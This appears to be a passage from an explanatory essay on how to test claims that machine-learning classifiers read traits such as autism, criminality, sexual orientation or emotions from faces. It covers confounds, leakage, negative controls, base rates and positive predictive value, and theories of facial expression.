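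Research built on such a design can spread widely, as a collection of children's faces shows. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, uploaded more than 2,900 photographs to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing machine-learning data, with half of the children labelled autistic and half not autistic. Piosenka described the source as "websites devoted to the subject of autism", according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. The publisher Springer Nature later concluded that the comparison photographs came from across the internet, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. If so, the two groups of photographs came from different sources, as in the criminality studies.

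The labels were also doubtful. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, pointed out that nobody can confirm whether any of the children is autistic without knowing who they are. A website about autism may well show siblings or models. The families had probably not agreed to let the pictures be used in research. When a Kaggle user raised these concerns, Piosenka answered that the images were public and that trying to help detect autism early was as ethical as anyone could be.

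By May 2022 Kaggle had removed the collection for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive, and other people posted copies, one of which had grown to 3,374 images. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version.

In autumn 2025 Springer Nature was investigating two unrelated papers, one of which contained odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. Both turned out to use Piosenka's photographs. The publisher searched the rest of its output and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and to take down the full text of all but one. It retracted the first five from mid-November onwards, and most of the rest by March 2026. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers put expressions of concern on 25 articles. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) records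 that PLOS One retracted two papers in December 2025 and that the journal Heliyon issued an expression of concern in April 2026. In March 2026 several papers from other publishers were still available and unretracted.

Faces may still carry information about autism. Gail Alvares, who studies autism at the Kids Research Institute Australia, considers this reasonable to investigate because a fetus's face and brain develop at around the same time. But Alvares says a study would need a large, tightly controlled set of photographs, given with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis.

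Such a study would collect photographs of both groups from one source, ideally taken with the same camera in the same room by a photographer who does not know the diagnoses. This removes differences that come from the source, but not differences between the people themselves, such as age, glasses or make-up. That is why the dispute over sexual orientation continued even though all of Kosinski and Wang's main photographs came from one dating site.

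Looking up the source can also reveal that the data are not what a paper claims. *Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes two journal papers and a preprint that tested lie detection from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. One of their two datasets came from an experiment by Wolsink and colleagues, who had recorded sweating and breathing but no EEG. Within three days of a complaint, the journal decided to retract both papers.

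### Matching the groups

Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise fraudsters from photographs and tests it on 1,000 new people, half of whom have been convicted of fraud. Most of the convicted people appear in ID portraits taken against a plain wall, and most of the others appear in snapshots taken at home. The invented counts below show whom the classifier flags.

| | Plain wall | Home snapshot |
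|---|---|---|
| Fraud conviction | 460 people, 446 flagged | 40 people, 4 flagged |
| No conviction | 40 people, 36 flagged | 460 people, 14 flagged |

The classifier flags 450 of the convicted people and clears 450 of the others, so its accuracy is 90%. But among people without a conviction, it flags 36 of the 40 photographed in front of a plain wall and only 14 of the 460 photographed at home.

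To match the groups on background, the company keeps everyone in the two cells of 40 and randomly picks 40 people from each of the two cells of 460. Background then no longer predicts conviction. We would expect the classifier to be right about 39 of the convicted people at the wall, 4 of the convicted people at home, 4 of the others at the wall and 39 of the others at home, for a total of 86 out of 160, or 54%. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five.

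The matched test shows that this classifier relied almost entirely on the background. It doesn't rule out that faces contain information about fraud, because training on photographs with mismatched backgrounds would have done little to make the classifier use such information. To test for it, the company would have to match the backgrounds in the training photographs too.

Researchers can match on age, sex, ethnicity and setting in the same way, but matching on all four at once leaves few people to compare. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and three settings make 120 combinations, so a collection of 1,000 people averages about eight people in each, and some combinations will contain people from only one of the groups being compared. Researchers also can't match on anything they didn't record, which is why Wu and Zhang could not match on social status.

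A confound-only baseline is often easier. The researcher gives a simple model only the suspected confounds and measures its accuracy. In the invented example, a program that flags everyone in front of a plain wall, without using their faces, correctly classifies 920 of the 1,000 people. That is 92%, higher than the classifier's 90%, so the classifier's score is no evidence that it can read faces. Similarly, if most of the liars in a set of videos are men, a program given only each speaker's sex will do better than chance at detecting lies.

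If the baseline predicts the trait well, the confounds could explain the classifier's result, though the classifier may have used other cues. A low baseline score rules out only the confounds on the list, and only as precisely as the researcher measured them. For example, if the baseline uses the age range "30 to 45" and the photograph shows a man of about 44, the classifier can beat the baseline by using age more precisely.

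### Keeping the answers out of the test

Another reason for a high score is leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, including autism diagnosis and affective computing, which tries to recognise emotions. The real number is probably higher, because these are only the cases that other researchers happened to catch, usually by reading a paper without its code.

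In trait inference studies, the same people often appear in both the training and the test set, as they may have done in Hashemi and Hall's study. Suppose a collection has five photographs each of 200 people, and a program randomly assigns four-fifths of the photographs to training. Nearly every person in the test set will then have other photographs in the training set, so the network can raise its score just by recognising people. A person-wise split prevents this by putting all of a person's photographs in the same set. Any duplicates have to be removed before the split, because the same picture can appear twice under different file names.

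A person-wise split doesn't stop a model from using the plain wall as a cue, since new fraudsters would stand in front of it too. It also doesn't prevent the other kinds of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Researchers may use the whole dataset, including the test set, to choose which measurements to give the model. They may include an input that reveals the answer, as in a study that used prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. Or they may leave out hard cases. One autism study excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than the real task.

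Removing leakage can change a field's conclusions. Several papers on predicting civil wars reported that complex machine learning models were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantially better.

### Hiding or editing one cue

The researcher can also remove the face from every photograph and train a classifier on the background alone. If this classifier scores far above chance, the labels correlate with the background. But a score near chance does not rule out that the original classifier uses lighting, sharpness or expression, which are all visible within the face.

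In masking, a researcher covers one region of an image at a time and checks whether a trained classifier gets worse. *Mask of Truth* reports this kind of test on medical images. It found strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant parts of chest X-rays. It found no sign of this in photographs of the back of the eye, used to detect glaucoma, but warns that a shortcut can lie within the relevant region, where masking will not expose it.

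Masking can mislead in two other ways. A black rectangle is unlike anything in the training photographs, so the score may fall because the picture is strange. If several regions contain the same information, covering any one of them barely changes the score, so they can all look unimportant.

Editing a single cue is more precise. A researcher can add glasses to a photograph of a man, leave everything else alone and see whether his score changes. *RoentMod* describes software that edits chest X-rays in a similar way. Its developers added signs of one disease to scans with no abnormal findings, then checked the predictions of existing diagnostic models. The models also gave higher probabilities for diseases that the developers had not added, perhaps because the diseases often occurred together in the training data. However, editing software may change more than the researcher intended. For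 example, a program that makes a face look older may also make it look sadder.

### Why a saliency map doesn't settle it

Many papers include a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a picture that most affected the output. A map can expose a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions networks that detect a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. If a map highlights the drain, the developer knows there is a problem.

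A heat map that highlights the right region is much weaker evidence, because it shows where the network found something but not what it found. If the map highlights the mouth, the network may be using the shape of the lips, a smile, lipstick or how sharply the camera focused. Kosinski and Wang's heat maps, in which the face mattered most, are equally compatible with the network using jaw shape or make-up. The glaucoma researchers ran into the same limitation.

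Software also draws a map when there is nothing sensible to find. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, and the maps highlighted parts of the knee.

### Tests where the trait can't be the answer

The bean experiment is a negative control, a run of the whole procedure on a task where the supposed signal cannot exist. Eating beans is not thought to leave a mark on the knee, so the network must have used other information, perhaps cues to the patients' sex, age or ethnicity, which could be related to both their diet and their X-rays. If a study used the same procedure to predict a personality trait from knee X-rays, its claim that knees reveal personality would be no more credible than a claim that they reveal who eats beans.

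As a control, Liu and He drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could do so only by memorising individual pictures, which doesn't help with new ones. This is good evidence that their 84.7% accuracy reflected real differences between collections and not a fault in the procedure.

The most useful negative control removes the trait but keeps the suspected confound. Wu and Zhang's random labels removed both, so their test could not distinguish a classifier that recognizes criminals' faces from one that recognizes police photographs. For the autism collection, a researcher could test whether a classifier can separate photographs of two groups of children known not to be autistic, one from websites about autism and the other from elsewhere. If it could, it would have to be using the source of the photographs or some other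 difference between the families.

Some studies of fingerprints seem to have served as unintended negative controls. More than a dozen papers since 2023 report that AI can predict blood type from fingerprints with high accuracy, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). Researchers in Australia say the fingerprints appear to come from a collection that never included blood types. If someone had assigned the labels at random, a sound test would have given results near chance. To explain the high accuracy, either the labels correlated with some other feature of the images, the training and test sets shared copies of the same prints, or the reported results are not genuine.

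### Testing on somebody else's data

Bowyer and colleagues' mugshot classifier failed a cross-dataset test. Torralba and Efros ran the same kind of test on programs that recognise cars. The programs' average score was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. One program found cars only in the collection it was trained on.

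The pictures without cars caused part of the problem. A collection can contain only a small sample of the things that are not cars, so a classifier may learn just enough to tell cars from that sample. When Torralba and Efros tested their detectors on car-free pictures from all six collections, the performance of three detectors fell by about 20%. Similarly, a classifier that separates convicted fraudsters from office workers has not learned how fraudsters differ from farmers.

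A cross-dataset test can catch confounds that nobody thought of, which matching and baselines cannot do. But the score may also drop because the second dataset defines the trait differently, includes older people, or was collected with worse cameras. A classifier may also pass the test by relying on a confound that both datasets share. If straight women wear more eyeshadow than lesbians on two dating sites, a classifier that detects eyeshadow will work on both.

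### What X-rays reveal that radiologists can't see

A classifier can sometimes detect something that no expert can see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The networks achieved an AUC between 91% and 99% on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

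Gichoya and colleagues then tried many of the tests described above. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 55%, and diagnoses alone at most 61%. Age, sex, disease and build together gave 65%. The networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, and when the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Covering any one-ninth of the image hardly affected performance, and in most cases the networks did almost as well with one-ninth alone as with the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps had highlighted, the AUC was still at least 67%. After these tests, the researchers still could not say which cue the networks used.

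So "humans cannot see it" doesn't refute a claim about faces either. But the X-ray result is far better supported than most claims about faces. The labels were the patients' own reports of the trait the networks predicted, baselines that used only the confounds scored low, and the networks worked at other hospitals.

The result also means that a hidden attribute can be the confound. If X-rays reveal race, and one racial group in a hospital has more of some disease, a network trained to diagnose it can use race as a shortcut, and a radiologist inspecting the images will not notice. Similarly, a network that supposedly detects honesty from voices might be picking up age, illness or a regional origin that no listener can hear.

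*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) shows how a network can appear to detect race by using other traits correlated with it. The network predicted race from ultrasound videos of the heart with an AUC between 63% and 71% at a second hospital. A model given only the patients' other illnesses reached 62%. The researchers then built datasets in which race and sex were correlated to different degrees. With equal proportions of men and women in each group, the network was only slightly better than chance at telling white patients from others. As the datasets approached one in which all the white patients were men and all the others were women, the AUC approached 84%, about what the network achieved when predicting sex.

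Duffy and colleagues think such shortcuts explain most of the race prediction from ultrasound. They accept that this may not apply to X-rays, where scores were much higher. They also note that both hospitals mostly used the same model of ultrasound machine, which could have made results at the second hospital look better than they would elsewhere.

### When matching removes a real effect

In one of Gichoya and colleagues' tests, the AUC did fall, from between 94% and 97% to 75%. For this test, they trained a network on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each racial group. The original networks may have relied partly on signs of disease, or the new network may have learned less because balancing a dataset usually means discarding images.

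Even a drop in accuracy that comes only from matching can be hard to interpret. Suppose that 70 out of 100 extraverts smile in their photographs, and 40 out of 100 introverts. A classifier that labels everyone who smiles an extravert and everyone else an introvert is right about 130 of the 200 people, or 65%. Once the researcher matches the groups on smiling, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, as the fraud classifier's fell when the company matched on background.

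The conclusion should be different, though. A fraud conviction doesn't make people stand in front of a plain wall for photos taken at home, but extraversion may well make people smile. If it does, smiling is one way the trait shows, and matching on it removes part of a real effect. Statisticians call this over-control. Because the arithmetic is the same in both examples, a researcher can't detect over-control from the counts alone and needs an argument about what causes what.

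Matching on the camera, the website or the person's age is usually safe, because a personality trait can't change someone's age. Matching on expression, grooming, weight or occupation is riskier, because personality may affect them. In the study of MBA graduates, controls for attractiveness and for features of the photograph removed more than half of the men's pay gap. If conscientious men take more care over their appearance, some of what those controls removed reflected personality. Publishing the figures with and without controls, as that study did, is better than treating the lower one as the truth.

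The relevant measure of performance depends on the claim. A classifier that relies on smiles can still support the claim that photographs reveal extraversion. But anyone claiming that extraversion is visible in the bones of the face has to show that the classifier still works when everyone has the same expression.

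## What does a reported accuracy mean when the trait is rare?

When a trait is rare, a classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags, even if its results are free of confounds and leakage. A small error rate among the many people who lack the trait can produce more flags than a high success rate among the few who have it.

Someone who has been flagged will want to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the trait. Wu and Zhang calculated it for their criminality classifier after a journalist took its accuracy of about 90% to mean that nine in ten of the men it flagged would be criminals. They used a sensitivity of 89%, a false positive rate (the share of non-criminals flagged) of 7%, and a base rate of 0.36%, which they gave as China's crime rate.

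Among 100,000 men, 360 would then be criminals and 99,640 would not. The classifier would flag 89% of the criminals, or about 320 men, and 7% of the others, or about 6,975. Only 320 of the 7,295 flagged men would be criminals, which is 4.39%. Bayes' formula gives the same answer in one step:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

= (0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.0439.

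In Wu and Zhang's own collection, 39% of the photographs showed criminals. With that base rate, the formula gives a PPV of about 89% for the same classifier.

The 0.36% base rate is doubtful because a crime rate usually counts offences in a year, whereas the classifier's label covered men convicted at any time. If 2% of men fitted the label, the PPV would be about 21%. The 7% false positive rate is even more doubtful, because the classifier may have been detecting the source of each picture. In that case, nobody knows how often it would flag innocent men photographed by the same street camera. The 4.39% PPV therefore depends on the published performance holding up outside the study.

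### How strong a flag has to be

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges Bayes' formula to find how good a classifier must be for half its flags to be right. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and multiplying the odds that someone has the trait by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. Wu and Zhang's classifier has a ratio of 0.89 ÷ 0.07, or about 12.7, so a flag raises the odds that a man is a criminal from 1:277 to about 1:22. For half its flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 277. At the same sensitivity, the classifier could then flag only one innocent man in about 310, instead of one in 14.

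Pollanen applies this to the tools US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence if released before trial. Where 3% of released defendants are rearrested for violence, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for its flags to be right half the time, and Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6. In data from one Florida county, COMPAS had a ratio of 4.3 and its flags were right 47% of the time, but the base rate there was 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, with the same ratio, its flags would be right 12% of the time.

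Without doing the arithmetic, people are bad at estimating how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, yet even physicians often give the sensitivity when asked for this figure.

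### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Moving the threshold can raise the PPV, but the classifier then misses more cases. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, calculated the results of testing 10,000 employees at an agency, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an AUC of 90%, which it considered higher than polygraphs achieve in practice.

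| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84% |
| Set to catch 50% | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 97% |
| Set to catch 20% | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 0 | – | 99.9% |

At the most lenient threshold, the test flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The strictest threshold flags only 39 loyal employees but misses eight of the ten spies. Moving from the strictest to the most lenient catches six more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. The accuracy column doesn't help the agency choose a threshold, because accuracy rises as the test misses more spies and is highest if the agency flags nobody.

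A positive result on the same test is far more likely to be correct when guilt is common, as it may be in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the lenient threshold flags 4,800 people, and 4,000 of them (83%) are guilty. The National Research Council concluded that the base rate affects the number of false accusations per correct one much more than the threshold or the test's AUC does.

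Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false accusations to accept to catch one more spy, which no dataset can settle. The National Research Council called thresholds policy choices and found that government agencies showed little awareness of making one. It also described how calling hard cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the calculation can raise the reported accuracy without improving the test. In nine sets of results from the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of tests with no verdict ranged from 0 to 50%.

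### The top 10 and the top 100

A classifier can be much more reliable about the people it scores highest than about everyone it flags. *Author Note* describes a simulated group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, scored by a classifier with an AUC of 91%, about what Kosinski and Wang's own classifier achieved with five photographs per man.

| Men flagged | Gay men among them | PPV | Share of the 70 gay men found |
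|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% |

Very few straight men get the highest scores, so the top 10 contains only one mistake. Further down the list, fewer gay men remain, and a growing share of the men flagged come from the 930 who are straight. Even a perfect classifier would include 30 straight men in its top 100, because the group has only 70 gay men. The result of nine out of ten also comes from a small sample, and another simulated group could easily give eight or ten.

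These figures support part of Kosinski and Wang's warning about privacy. Someone who wanted to expose a few gay men could use the top of the list and make few mistakes, if the photographs resembled those on the dating site. A government that tried to find most gay men this way would flag more straight men than gay ones.

The classifier's 91% is an AUC, so some critics were wrong to compare it with the 93% accuracy of calling everyone straight. Kosinski and Wang accepted the critics' arithmetic but replied that a flag can be informative even if the classifier doesn't beat 93%. They are right, since a man's probability of being gay rises from 7% to 47% if the classifier ranks him in the top 100 of 1,000 men. The classifier's accuracy depends on how many men it flags. Flagging the top 100 makes 76 mistakes (53 straight men flagged and 23 gay men missed), for an accuracy of 92.4%. Flagging only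 the top 10 makes 62 mistakes, for an accuracy of 93.8%.

### Why balanced tests and AUC hide the problem

Researchers who study a rare trait often test on equal numbers of people with and without it, because a random sample would contain too few cases. Such a test can still measure sensitivity and specificity accurately, but its PPV applies only to a population in which half the people have the trait.

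*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies, many of them based on health records. One used 600 children treated in emergency departments, chosen so that 47% were self-harm cases, and its algorithm had a PPV of 90%. Another followed 15,644 women treated in hospital for their mental health, of whom 1.4% were later treated for self-harm, and its algorithm had a PPV of 6%. The two algorithms had almost the same sensitivity (86% in the study of children and 83% in the study of women). The algorithm in the study of women had lower specificity (81% against 92%), but that explains only part of the gap in PPV, because at a base rate of 1.4% the algorithm from the study of children would have had a PPV of about 13%.

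AUC doesn't reflect the problem even when the test sample is realistic, because it weights the groups with and without the trait equally, however rare the trait is. The National Research Council's imaginary test has an AUC of 90% among both the suspects and the employees. When the threshold is set to catch 80% of the guilty, the test produces one false accusation for every five correct ones among the suspects, and about 1,000 for every five among the employees. In the studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, AUCs ranged from 69% to 93%, but the pooled PPVs were only 6% to 17%.

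### Taking a score to a new population

Some software reports a probability instead of a flag. Such a score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequencies, so that 90% of the people who score 90% have the trait. Calibration in one population doesn't carry over to another with a different base rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a score on a sample where half the people have the trait, and a customer uses it where 1% do. In the sample, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds before any test are 1 to 1 in the sample but 1 to 99 in the customer's population, so the same score there means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

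The customer can correct the scores in this way if it knows the base rate and if the people with and without the trait are otherwise like those in the sample. But the correction adds no information about who has the trait. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing people's order does not change the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold. The man with the tenth-highest score still has the tenth-highest score after a sound correction, which only makes clear how weak the evidence against him is.

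The two populations may also differ in ways that change the error rates. Pollanen gives an invented example of two groups, in each of which 3% of people will commit violence. Police watch one group more closely, so its peaceful members have longer records. A tool that counts items on the record flags 1.1% of peaceful people in the less-watched group and 14.8% in the other. Its PPV is 64% in the less-watched group and about 11% in the other, although its sensitivity is the same in both. A lie detector that responded to nervousness would have a lower PPV among travellers with reason to fear officials, even if they lied just as often as other travellers.

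The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. At the US Department of Energy, 85 of the first 2,000 employees given a screening polygraph showed a "significant response", and all 85 then admitted minor security infractions. If the test was meant to find spies, all 85 were false alarms, assuming none of them was hiding something worse. Some officials took the admissions as evidence of high accuracy, but the National Research Council had heard that almost everyone with a clearance had committed an infraction. If the test was meant to find any infraction, picking people at random would therefore also have a PPV close to 100%. To learn whether the polygraph did better, the department would have had to put some of the employees who passed through the same questioning.

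### Can a weak tool serve as a first filter?

Defenders of a weak tool can reply that nobody needs to act on a flag alone, and that the tool could narrow down whom to investigate, as a mammogram narrows down who needs a biopsy. The arithmetic partly supports this. If an agency can investigate 1,606 of its 10,000 employees, a random selection would include one or two of the ten spies, while the test with an AUC of 90% would include eight.

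Most of that advantage disappears with a weaker test. According to figures from the National Research Council, a test with an AUC of 60%, set to catch 80% of spies, falsely flags 741 people for every spy it catches. To find eight spies, the agency would have to investigate more than 5,900 people, and a random selection of that size would include about six spies. The formula that Kosinski and colleagues fitted to standardised photographs predicted political views with an AUC of roughly 62%.

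A filter also needs a more accurate second test. A biopsy can establish whether a lump is cancer, but the National Research Council knew of no more accurate test that could follow a polygraph in screening for spies. A second test of the same quality is not enough. If it also catches 80% of spies and flags 16% of loyal employees, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about six spies and 256 loyal employees will fail both. If both tests respond to nervousness, nervous people will tend to fail both, and the second test will clear even fewer loyal employees.

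Whether there is a good follow-up check depends on what the filter is meant to detect. If software flags travellers who may be carrying drugs, an officer can search their bags and settle the matter in minutes. But no search can confirm or clear someone flagged as having a terrorist's temperament, and the suspicion may stay on file.

The harm to people wrongly flagged must also be small. A bag search delays a traveller by a few minutes. By contrast, the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of those officers were in effect suspended for years. The National Research Council advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Agencies can limit the number of investigations by setting a threshold that flags few people, but then most spies pass the test.

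The National Research Council found that many officials treated a pass as clearance. At the strictest threshold in its example, 8 of the 9,959 employees who pass are spies, so passing lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The Council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests over 15 years of spying, at least until he had done considerable damage. An agency that relaxes its other precautions because everyone has passed may be less safe than one with no test.

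A filter can fail even when the people it flags are offered help rather than treated with suspicion. Hospitals could use an algorithm to decide which patients treated for self-harm get more intensive care, but patients it wrongly scores as low risk may then get less care. Spittal and colleagues found pooled sensitivities between 45% and 82%, so the algorithms missed about a fifth to just over half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. They advise hospitals to assess the needs of every patient treated for self-harm instead.

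## Can a system recognise what a person feels?

Recognising emotions from faces is a more reasonable task than recognising criminals, because an emotion may begin and end within a minute and a face can change with it. Bowyer and colleagues rejected every attempt to read criminality from faces but treated emotion recognition as sound. Their argument about the five photographs doesn't apply to it, because an angry man's face may well differ from his face an hour earlier. This doesn't establish whether existing systems can recognise emotions.

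Suppose a woman in a meeting lowers her brows and narrows her eyes. Software could report that her brows moved, that most people who saw a picture of her would call her angry, or that she is angry. If she is squinting at small print on a slide, the first two reports could be true and the third false.

Some products only need to detect a facial movement. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes doors at a Canon subsidiary's office in Beijing that opened when someone grinned, whether or not the person was happy. It also reports that in 2005 a program rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, figures nobody can check against the sitter's feelings. Microsoft once made a stronger claim, about feelings themselves. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes the company's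 website as saying that emotions such as anger and contempt are "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its emotion-recognition feature.

### From movements to emotion words

In 1978, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, the standard way of describing facial movements. It gives each visible movement a number, called an action unit. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, so a coder records a smile with raised cheeks as 6 + 12. These numbers describe muscle movements, not feelings. A developer can test software that detects action units by comparing its output with trained coders' frame-by-frame coding of the same video.

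Naming an emotion also requires a rule for matching facial movements to feelings, and experts use different rules. In one rule that Barrett and colleagues list, an angry expression combines lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips. In an international study, the anger pattern common to all the cultures included only the lowered brows and tightened eyelids. People also make those two movements when they concentrate or face the sun.

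*More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examines the studies cited as evidence that a smile with raised cheeks, known as the Duchenne smile, is the sign of real pleasure. It concludes that none of them fully supports the idea that such smiles indicate only felt pleasure.

### What the labels record

Most face-reading systems skip the action units and learn emotion words directly from labelled photographs. FER2013, one of the best-known collections, contains 35,887 small greyscale pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues built it by searching Google Images for faces with words such as "blissful" and "enraged", sorting the results into seven categories and having people remove pictures that didn't fit. In a small informal test, people matched the final labels about 65% of the time.

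Mollahosseini and colleagues built AffectNet, a larger collection, by searching the web in six languages. Twelve annotators labelled about 440,000 faces, usually with one annotator per picture. When two labelled the same picture, they agreed 60.7% of the time.

Nobody asked the people in either collection what they were feeling, and many may have been models or actors. Accuracy on these collections therefore measures agreement with annotators. A network that scores 75% on FER2013 predicts the labels better than people do, perhaps because it has learned patterns in which images the search engine returned and how the labellers classified them.

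*Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) finds that annotators often disagree, and that the emotion word they choose often fits poorly with their ratings of how pleasant and intense the emotion seems and how in control the person seems. Some researchers would rather keep every annotator's answer, so that a face could be labelled 60% angry and 40% determined. This represents the annotators' judgements more accurately, but they may disagree about the face of someone who is sure of being angry.

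Annotators' answers also depend on who they are and what else they see and hear, even though these don't affect what the person in the picture feels. Shyer young adults in China judged other people's expressions to be more intense, but those in Canada did not (Dolan, 2026, *Shyness makes facial expressions seem more intense, but only in certain cultures*). Ominous music can make a friendly face seem threatening, according to a report of another experiment (Dolan, 2026, *Horror soundtracks can make friendly smiles feel eerie and threatening, study finds*).

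### Two theories of emotion

According to basic emotion theory, a few emotions, such as anger, fear and disgust, evolved to deal with recurring problems, and each has a typical expression that people everywhere share. Ekman's best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea, where in the late 1960s he and Friesen told short stories to people who had seen few outsiders and no films, and asked them to pick the face that matched each story. They mostly chose the face the researchers expected, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

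*What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) describes a combined analysis of about 100 studies in which 22,000 people from 20 countries labelled posed scowls as anger more often than chance would predict. Participants often chose from a short list of words. The result is good evidence that people in many countries associate scowling with anger, but it cannot show how often angry people scowl. Barrett and Theriault complain that developers build software that detects scowls and then call it anger detection.

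Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that anger has no typical expression in nature. In this view, "anger" is a name for a varied collection of episodes, each of which the brain puts together from the state of the body, past experience and the situation. Someone angry at an obstacle may scowl, laugh or keep a straight face, depending on what is useful at the time.

Basic emotion theorists also have an explanation for straight faces, which is that people modify their natural expressions to follow display rules, such as not scowling at a boss. (Ekman thought that a hidden emotion could still show in a very brief "micro-expression", an idea also used in lie detection.) Even if the display-rule explanation is correct, it doesn't help a system recognise what an employee feels, because an office camera records the expression left after the employee has followed the rule.

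The theory's current defenders also claim less than some software companies do. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, gaze, touch and posture. Keltner and Cordaro have also written that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. So neither camp supports reading any emotion from a single photograph.

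### How often the expected face appears

To test whether feelings produce the predicted expressions, researchers have to provoke an emotion, ask about it and record the face. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined such studies for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On a scale where 1 would mean that the full expression always accompanies the emotion, the average was 0.13, or 0.23 when they counted partial expressions. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

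Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They point out that the association between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the combined effects reported in earlier reviews. They also argue it would have been larger if the analysis had included more studies, especially those that track changes within one person.

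Both readings are partly right. The numbers are good evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected. But an effect that is large for social psychology can still be of little use for judging an individual. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Measurement error explains some of the weakness in the correlation, though probably not most of it. If the reports of feeling had a reliability of 0.7 and the facial coding 0.8, the correlation between the true values would be about 0.40.

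The complaint about studies within one person matters more for software. A man may smile more broadly the more amused he is, while his sister hardly smiles however amused she is. Comparing their smiles reveals little about who is more amused, but his smile may be a fairly good guide to his own amusement. A system that has learned one person's habits could therefore do better than one that judges strangers.

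In Western studies, people scowl in about 35% of angry episodes, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). Suppose software detects scowls perfectly and monitors people at 1,000 moments, during 100 of which they are angry. It will detect 35 scowls during anger and miss the other 65 angry moments. If people also scowl at 5% of the remaining 900 moments, because they are concentrating or confused, it will detect 45 scowls without anger. Only 35 of the 80 scowls, or 44%, would indicate anger. The 5% and the number of angry moments are invented, but the example shows that a scowl can be evidence of anger, raising its probability from 10% to 44%, even though inferring anger from a scowl would be wrong more often than right.

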